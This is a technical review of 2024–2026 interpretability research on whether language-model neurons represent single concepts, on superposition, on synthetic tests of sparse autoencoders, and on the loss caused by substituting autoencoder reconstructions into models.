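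The figure also depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata says the percentage changes depending on whether this counts as one job or three, and puts the share of non-arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent when only strong activations count, in fairly small samples. The auditing tool also affects the figure. It flagged some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity as unrelated because it checked only the preceding text, when the next word was often "boat".

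Ignoring a neuron's weak activations is risky if they represent different concepts from its strong ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to others, and that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. If a neuron typically reached 8 for ships and 2 for tax law, anyone who read only its top examples would call it a ship neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) provides some support for this concern. It splits a neuron's behaviour into several meanings, and its explanations matched activations better than single-pass explanations did on three open models. Some of that gain may come from revising each explanation repeatedly, which the single-pass methods don't do.

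### Removing the weak activations

A neuron's weak responses should hardly count as evidence against it being interpretable if the model doesn't use them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak responses matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. From a starting loss of 2, this would be a rise of 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6 percent less probability.

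So the weak activations contribute little to ordinary prediction, even combined. But the loss is an average over text, so a small average rise can hide a large rise on rare tokens, where a neuron's rare second meaning would matter. The result is also compatible with superposition, since the hand-built designs for computing with shared neurons also leave each neuron inactive most of the time.

Tigges and colleagues examined how many roles a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping the cases into modes. A mode is a computational role, so texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the surrounding neurons process them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede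 that some neurons are polysemantic even by this measure.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions. Using the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that is much too broad would also pass. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

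The descriptions work best when a neuron's activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons also have most of their influence on later layers in these ranges.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron can look as if it mixes unrelated concepts when people label it by the text that activates it and ignore its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". The neuron's existing automatic description doesn't mention John.

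Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates a layer's activations into tokens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that describes how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, and the lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. A second concept could therefore go undetected if the lens translates it badly, so the 1 percent figure depends on the lens's accuracy.

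The "John" neuron has a single function in next-token prediction, but it is a poor detector of discussions of hacking because it is also active for the Bible. Results in Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), are consistent with this. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

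Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE latents because the unmodified model itself computes a neuron's activation and adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. There is therefore no reconstruction error and no doubt that the variable exists. Researchers still have to show that their description of the neuron is right. Successful steering doesn't reveal what the neuron usually does, because steering can add the vector where the neuron would normally be inactive.

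### Circuits made of neurons

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though the neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a whole behaviour needs, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does". They measured agreement as the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

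Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributes to this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value. Faithfulness is the fraction of the behaviour that survives:

(score with the circuit − score with no neurons) / (full score − score with no neurons)

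"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the model with no neurons scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.8, then faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.94. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping everything else, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

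Circuits built from MLP neurons performed about as well as circuits built from SAE latents. SAE latents had looked far better in earlier comparisons, but those comparisons used the MLP block's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, whose coordinates the architecture leaves arbitrary. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents with RelP, a better way of estimating contributions. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed linear ones when computing gradients, and needs one backward pass where the older method used ten. They ran the final tests on the original, unmodified model, and they report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models.

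They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

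These experiments show that the neurons matter for the tasks, but they don't rule out other roles. A neuron could help with agreement in one sentence and with something unrelated in another, and a circuit for agreement would not show the second role. The model also uses around 100 neurons for a single distinction, between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want principled ways to cluster the neurons. A cluster of neurons that act together is quite close to a shared direction.

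### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity on only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by at most 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, as it did in the other families.

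| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The rise means that fully explaining one prediction involves a very large number of neurons, however readable each one is. It doesn't mean that neurons in larger models are harder to read, because a larger model may represent more things, each as cleanly as before.

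inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2 percent figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert, which is active on every token, and they left it untouched. Once the count includes that expert, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 percent for the same rise in loss. That is still a small share, so the basic finding of sparsity survives.

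Another objection is that the router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting of tokens. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

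The choice of text could also matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and prompts that require the model to learn a new pattern on the spot. A neuron with one function on ordinary text might have another on text like this, and much of what safety researchers hope to explain is unusual behaviour. None of these replies directly tests Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, though inneratom-ai plans a labelling study that would.

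### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B were readable and wrote a feature of its own, the residual stream would have to store those features in superposition. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in total, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The stream would therefore have to hold 112 features per dimension.

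Many neurons may instead write the same features, and the counts for Gemma 3 suggest that this must happen to some extent. The largest model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, and its stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each neuron wrote an equally strong feature in its own random direction, the interference with any one reading would be about √(286,000/5,376) ≈ 7 times the signal. This is a rough estimate, because real neurons differ in strength and their directions aren't random, but later layers could hardly read each neuron's contribution separately. It seems more likely that groups of neurons write along shared directions and that later layers read the sums.

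Shone and Dunlap have some evidence for shared directions, although they set out to defend single neurons as the unit of analysis. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. We would expect this if directions in the residual stream have stable meanings that many layers use.

The model's last step also reads more directions than the stream has dimensions. It scores every possible next token by taking a dot product with that token's own direction, and Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, or about 31 for each dimension. But some of these directions, such as those for "cat" and "cats", could be mostly the same, so the number of separate features behind them may be much smaller.

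Shared directions may not behave like simple features either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, they show that a network can use directions this way, but not that it normally does. The results are a good reason to test a direction at more than one strength.

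The consequences for SAEs depend on where researchers train them. An SAE trained on MLP activations is an alternative to using the neurons, which need no training and have no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with the neurons. The residual stream has no equivalent units because its coordinates are largely arbitrary, so researchers need a way to choose directions there even if every neuron turns out to represent a single concept.

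## Testing autoencoders where the true features are known

Researchers can't measure how well an SAE recovers a language model's features without a list of those features, but they can build data whose features they know. In the simplest experiments, they choose the feature directions, add a few of them together to make each activation, and check whether an SAE finds the directions again. No network produces or uses these activations, so such experiments can't show whether a latent matters to a computation. To test that, researchers use either a toy network small enough that they can read every feature's direction from its weights, or a small transformer trained on an artificial language whose rules they wrote.

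### 3,200 random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each feature had a 0.625 percent chance of appearing in any activation, independently of the others, so about 20 were active at once, with strengths that varied around 1. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once to match the data. The four were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents and requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself.

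They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. They measured recovery by each true direction's cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction.

TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many people would take as a sign that they had learned something about the features.

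A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can explain so much. The best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, so it accounts for about 12 percent of the activation's squared length. Twenty latents can together explain 67 percent if each removes just 5.4 percent of what the previous ones left. A dictionary unrelated to the true features could reach that level if the encoder selected suitable directions for each activation.

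In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as they probably are in language. The most frequent appeared in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. Each of the four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. In Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most frequent 8 percent of features account for 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43 percent account for 98.6 percent. If TopK found the most common features, it missed more than half of all features but very few of those present in a typical activation. That might be good enough for a general description of the data, but it would not help someone looking for a feature behind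 a dangerous behaviour that a model rarely shows.

### Was the task too hard?

In compressed sensing, recovering k active features out of m takes on the order of k·ln(m/k) dimensions. Here that is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the space has 100. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and practical algorithms usually need a small multiple of it, so this task is at or beyond the limit of what they can do.

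An SAE has a harder task than such an algorithm, because it has to learn the directions and then read each feature with a single dot product. In 100 dimensions, the interference from 20 active features is about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. At that level, roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features would read above 1, the strength of a typical feature that is present. Even an SAE with perfect decoder directions would often activate the wrong latents.

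TopK found nearly all the directions when they were equally common, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The other SAEs must have failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, though they don't test this. Their explanation is slightly surprising, because the true number of active features varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't. They also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to activations from a real model, and they call the advantage an artifact of the simplified set-up.

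### A larger and more structured test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once. Many features form hierarchies. For example, a feature like "golden retriever" can appear only when "dog" does, and "dog" excludes "bird". Other features tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

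The geometry is much easier in this benchmark, which has 768 dimensions, while the compressed-sensing scale is about 210. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also approximate the overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour as √(ln N/D) for N features in D dimensions. By this formula, nearest neighbours overlap about two and a half times as much in the 100-dimensional experiment as in the benchmark.

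None of the five SAE architectures tested recovered the features perfectly. F1 measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, combining precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that a linear method can detect these features, so the SAEs fell short for some reason other than the limits of linear detection.

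The benchmark also includes Matching Pursuit, an SAE with a more powerful encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. It had the highest explained variance of the five SAEs but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance went up while its recovery went down. We would expect this from the calculation with random directions, since a better search can make more use of accidental overlaps.

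Synthetic tests have so far given conflicting results about which architecture is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. Its average best cosine was 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100, against 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. The Matryoshka result conflicts with that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test plain TopK. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their earlier experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned several of theirs to the benchmark. I suspect this explains much of the difference.

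### From matching a direction to testing its effect

Besides measuring recovery, Bal tested what matched latents do in a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions. The features had decreasing importance, and the network represented the 22 most important and dropped the other 10. Its output stage was trained to rebuild every feature, so an experimenter can change a latent and measure how the output changes.

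Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13. The degraded SAE reconstructed the activations better, with about one thirty-fourth of the good SAE's squared error. On average, fewer than two features are active at once, and the activations have only 8 dimensions, so 13 active latents can combine to reconstruct almost any activation without matching a true feature.

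The audit first pairs each of the 22 features with the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 0.90 or more counts as recovery. Bal then feeds in 500 inputs that contain only that feature and counts how often the latent is active. If the latent is never active, Bal calls the match causally inert.

For ablation, Bal sets the latent to zero on the same inputs, decodes the result and runs the output stage. Ablation specificity is the fall in the target feature's output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. If the target falls by 0.5 and the others move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 would mean the edit affects the target about as much as it affects the other outputs on average. For steering, Bal takes inputs without the feature, forces the latent to a fixed value, and divides the target's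 rise by the average change in the other outputs.

An inert latent has an ablation specificity of zero, because setting it to zero changes nothing. An active latent that has no effect on the target also scores zero, so the audit records activity separately.

### One latent for two opposite features

The good SAE's two inert matches are the ones described earlier, in which one latent stands for two features that the toy network stores in opposite directions. For example, latent 78 was the best match for both features 1 and 8.

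When only feature 1 was present, latent 78 was active on every input and had an ablation specificity of 535. When only feature 8 was present, the encoder gave a negative value and the latent was never active, so a monitor using it to detect feature 8 would miss the feature every time. Yet the absolute value of the latent's cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997.

The same latent can still steer feature 8. Setting it to a negative value adds the reverse of its decoder direction, which is the direction of feature 8. Bal measured a steering specificity of 310 this way. The sign must be correct, because Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction and measured an effect of exactly zero on a test model where the matched latent's direction was opposite to the feature's. The output ReLU had hidden the change.

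This steering result is about the decoder direction, because the experimenter sets the latent to a negative value, which the encoder can't produce. The direction can be used to control the feature even though the latent is useless for detecting it.

The audit's own results suggest that better SAE training can remove this kind of inertness, although Bal argues that it can't. The toy network had a third opposite pair, features 2 and 4. One of them had an inert match in the degraded SAE, but both had active matches in the good SAE. With 128 latents for 22 features, an SAE has plenty of room to learn a separate latent for each end of a line. Keeping the sign of the cosine when scoring matches, as Korznikov and colleagues do, would also catch the problem, because latent 78 would not count as recovering feature 8.

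### How many matches were inert

Bal ran the audit twice on the toy network and once, in modified form, on GPT-2 small.

| Audit | Matches checked | Above the cosine bar | Inert and above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, degraded SAE | 22 | about 2 | 1 |
| First run, good SAE | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Rerun, degraded SAE | 22 | 18 | 3 |
| Rerun, good SAE | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 83 | 7 | 1 |

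The abstract of Bal's paper gives a much more alarming figure, stating that up to 77 percent of features passing the 0.90 bar were inert. This comes from the first run, where 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 matches were inert. But the paper names only one of those 17 as passing the bar, with a cosine of 0.92. The SAE's average recovery rate was 0.11, or about 2 features in 22, so most of the inert latents were poor matches, and it isn't surprising that they stayed inactive for features they didn't resemble.

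For the rerun, Bal removed sources of randomness such as multi-threading and retrained everything. In the degraded SAE, 3 of the 18 recovered features (17 percent) were inert, all from opposite pairs. Bal attributes the changed counts to the training settling on different weights. That explanation seems incomplete, and something else in the setup probably changed too, because recovery jumped from about 2 features to 18, while the first set of runs had varied by only one or two features between random seeds.

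One match in the degraded SAE was inert for a different reason. Its latent had a cosine of 0.924, but other latents had higher activations and filled the 13 places TopK allows. The latent was so close to the cut-off that tiny rounding differences affected the outcome. On a Windows build of the same software, 4 of 19 matches were inert, up from 3 of 18.

A high cosine was still informative overall. Among active latents, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Cosine therefore predicted causal effects less well in the degraded SAE, where checking was most needed, but two SAEs from one training run are weak evidence for a general rule.

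### The same audit on GPT-2

Bal audited a published SAE at one layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream. There are no true directions to compare with, so for each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote 8 prompts that contain the concept and 8 that don't, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Because this is a rough substitute, Bal set the threshold for a match at only 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had an inert latent.

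With so few cases, a standard 95 percent interval for the inert share runs from less than 1 percent to 58 percent. Median specificity was also far lower than in the toy network, at 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering. Either these latents affect many things besides their concept, or the test directions and prompts were too crude to pick out the right latents.

Bal also found that a few latents were the closest match for several unrelated concepts. One was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal reads this as a sign that the SAE has too few separate directions for these concepts, but leaves open that the method for finding concept directions is the cause. I find the second explanation at least as likely, because some of these matches had cosine similarities as low as 0.30, and averages over 8 prompts could easily share a component unrelated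 to the concepts. Unrelated concepts shared a closest latent more often when Bal tried prompts built from a common template.

### Latents that track grammar

In a toy network, the experimenter knows the features' directions, but the network does very little. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, instead trained two-layer transformers to write in three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English. More than 99 percent of the models' output was valid. The rules of each language determine which variables a writer must track, but not where a transformer stores them.

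In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands. A counter that starts at 1 can track how many expressions are still missing. An operator with n operands adds n − 1 to the counter and a digit subtracts 1, so a two-operand operator followed by two digits takes it to 2, then 1, then 0, when the expression is complete. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when the counter was at 1, with a correlation of 0.97. In the English fragment, they found latents for adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.999.

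They then ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and held one latent at a fixed value. If the model relied on the counter latent, setting it to its maximum should make the model stop after one more expression. In their four examples, the prompts needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many whether they set the latent to zero, its maximum or minus its maximum. For the adjective latent, they set it to a range of values at every token and saw almost no change in the mix of words or in how often the sentences were grammatical.

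Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents are only correlated with the grammar, but the result has another possible explanation. In their English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, and the model almost never breaks the rules, so it must use some information about which words are adjectives. The SAE with the adjective latent has 1,024 latents, and up to 128 of them can be active for a 128-dimensional activation. After the experimenters change one latent, the others may still identify the word. The experiment shows that this latent alone doesn't control the model's output, but it doesn't show whether the model doesn't use the latent's direction or also has the same information elsewhere. Changing several related latents together would help separate these cases.

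Even the correlations depend on the SAE's design. In the English fragment, TopK SAEs without normalisation kept 92 percent of the model's output valid on average, but normalising both inputs and reconstructions reduced this to 0.4 percent. SAEs with an L1 penalty never exceeded about 1 percent. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports a similar dependence in small transformers trained on a formal grammar. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched parts of speech imperfectly, and the best sparsity differed for each part of speech. The best latents of another design, SpaDE, matched them perfectly.

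### Training for causal effects

An ordinary SAE gets no reward for finding directions that affect the output, so Menon and colleagues added one to the training loss. Take two tokens with latent vectors z₁ and z₂, and let g be the function that decodes a latent vector and runs the rest of the model. The extra term is the squared difference between

g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) and λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first token gives "noun" a score of 4, the second gives it 0 and λ is one half, then a half-and-half mixture of their latents should give it a score of 2. They pair each token with the one in the same sequence whose latents are most similar, so that the term rewards small, targeted changes.

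This partly worked in the English fragment. Raising a latent for adjectives now made the model write more nouns, as the grammar requires. But once the mix of words shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply.

The extra term also favours latents whose effect on the output is close to linear, and attention is much less linear than an MLP block. Menon and colleagues found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors are the same wherever they appear. The new method found no latent for nouns. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to work out. The method also found nothing in the bracket and arithmetic languages, so it missed the counter even though it was meant to find causally important features.

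If researchers train an SAE to find directions that change a model's output in a desired way, a later experiment that finds those changes only confirms that the training worked. They still need separate evidence that the original model uses those directions when nobody intervenes.

### What carries over to language models

When the true features are known, researchers can check their tests as well as the SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a perfect SAE on the SynthSAEBench data, with the true directions as its decoder and the exact feature strengths as its latents. Nobody can build such an SAE for a language model. The paper also includes SAEs with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. A good benchmark should score the perfect SAE well above those with random weights or a shuffled decoder.

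Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an architecture has little hope on a real model if it fails on data where features are linear directions by construction. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect that more realism would only make their task harder. But the synthetic data may not be easier in every way that matters. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on it with 73,728 latents, typically 160 of them active. If the model had that many real features, with that many active, the compressed-sensing scale would be about 980 dimensions, well under half of what the model has. Their synthetic task had no such margin. But if the model had a billion features with the same number active, the scale would be about 2,500, and Gemma would have roughly as little margin as the synthetic task.

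Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy to match a language model, and that some concepts may not be linear directions at all. Failure rates on synthetic data therefore can't be used to estimate those of real SAEs. But Matching Pursuit's results show that explained variance can rise while recovery falls, and latent 78 shows that a latent can have a nearly perfect cosine with its feature and never detect it, so neither score is enough by itself on any model.

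## Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

An experimenter can test an SAE without a list of true features by checking how well the language model works with the SAE's reconstructions of its activations. The experimenter runs the model up to some layer, replaces the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ, usually at every token position, and then runs the remaining layers. If the model's predictions get much worse, the SAE has lost information the model uses.

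Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction is an intervention, even though the experimenter doesn't choose a latent to change. Since h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error, the swap subtracts e from the activation. Suppose the activation holds "French" at strength 2 and "past tense" at 0.5, and the SAE returns "French" at 1.8 and "legal document" at 0.3. The later layers then receive a weaker French signal, no past tense signal, and a legal document signal that wasn't in the original activation. The damage to the predictions reflects the combined effect of all three errors.

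### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the rise in cross-entropy, the model's usual training loss. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the probability the model gives the correct token typically falls by 33 percent, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability and e^−0.4 is 0.67.

KL divergence compares the two predictions across all possible tokens:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

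Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the probability after substitution. KL divergence detects changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the original model gives 0.2 to the correct token, 0.7 to "river" and 0.1 to "bank", and substitution swaps the last two probabilities. The loss at this position doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.7 ln 7 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or 1.17. But KL divergence also counts shifts in probability among wrong tokens, and those shifts may not be worth explaining.

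Many papers convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

(zero-ablation loss − substituted loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss)

The zero-ablation loss is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. With a clean loss of 2.0, a zero-ablation loss of 10.0 and a substituted loss of 2.4, loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95 percent. That score is misleadingly high, because substituting the SAE's reconstruction lowers the correct token's probability by a third.

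The score is high because the baseline loss is so high. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model erases everything the earlier layers wrote there. Even a badly degraded model with a loss of 5.0 would score 62.5 percent. If a gentler ablation gave a baseline loss of 6.0, the original SAE's score would drop from 95 to 90 percent with no change in the SAE.

An SAE can also explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still make the model's predictions worse. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reports SAEs for layers 7 to 11 that explain 91 to 93 percent of the variance. Replacing one layer's activations with its SAE's reconstructions raised the loss from 3.3 to between 3.45 and 3.57, which means the model typically gave the correct token 14 to 24 percent less probability.

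### The loss in terms of compute

Gao and colleagues suggest that a more meaningful scale is the pretraining compute a model would need to reach the loss measured after substitution. When they substituted reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered.

The two numbers differ so much because the loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. Raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 is then equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which leaves 2.6 percent of it. Raising it from 4.0 to 4.4 is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.1²⁰, or about 7, which leaves 15 percent. A fixed rise in loss is therefore more serious in a better model.

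Rare features contribute little to the average loss, so an SAE could miss most of them and still score well. The 10 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features. A large model with a distorted activation also differs from a small model with the same average loss, and may do better on some texts and worse on others. Converting loss to compute requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the same family of models, which outside researchers often lack. Most later papers report the rise in loss instead.

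### Several layers at once

Describing a computation that runs through several layers requires an SAE at each layer. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted up to 15 public SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, each with 50 active latents per token.

| SAEs inserted | Loss | Loss after adapting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
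| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs, the model did worse than one that ignores the context and predicts tokens only from how common they are. With 15, its loss was close to the 11.8 it would get by guessing at random among its 128,256 tokens. Seven SAEs, placed at different layers from the five, did less damage, so the number of SAEs isn't the only thing that matters.

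The right-hand column shows the results after Chen and colleagues adapted the model to the SAEs. They froze the SAEs and the original weights, and trained small additions to the weight matrices so that the model's predictions with the SAEs in place matched its original ones. This works well, but it produces a somewhat different model. An explanation of the adapted model may be wrong about why the original model gave a particular answer, because the adapted model was trained only to match the original's outputs.

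Errors build up across layers because each SAE was trained on clean activations but receives activations that earlier SAEs have altered. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Gemma 2 9B. Replacing the activations at four to seven layers with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs, each with 160 active latents, raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37.

Much of a layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers, so the paper's own method, ReSAE, fits a linear map plus a constant from one selected layer to the next and trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. This reduced the rise to between 0.74 and 1.09. When each SAE received the original model's clean activation instead, the rise was only 0.03 to 0.06, so nearly all of the remaining damage came from SAEs receiving input already altered by earlier SAEs. Part of ReSAE's advantage may come from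 using more latents, because each later reconstruction builds on the earlier ones and so draws on latents from several layers.

Even a rise of 0.74 roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token. But on the smaller Pythia 1.4B, ReSAE again got a lower loss than ordinary SAEs with clean inputs, although it explained less of the variance (78 to 86 percent, compared with 82 to 90 percent). So an SAE can reconstruct an activation less accurately and still keep more of the information that later layers use.

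Poduval and colleagues also compared the rise in loss from replacing several layers together with the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. If two SAEs raise the loss by 0.3 and 0.5 separately but by 0.6 together, the difference is −0.2. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, this difference was strongly negative, especially when few latents were active. One likely reason is that a later SAE can't remove information that an earlier one has already removed. In Llama, by contrast, the loss jumped from 3.55 with three SAEs to 9.88 with five. Single-layer results are therefore a poor guide to the combined effect of several SAEs, and the error can go in either direction.

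### Are the errors unusually harmful?

An SAE's errors might be harmless noise, or they might fall on directions that the model relies on. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called the errors pathological because the reconstructions raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, which remained when Gurnee changed the activation at only one token.

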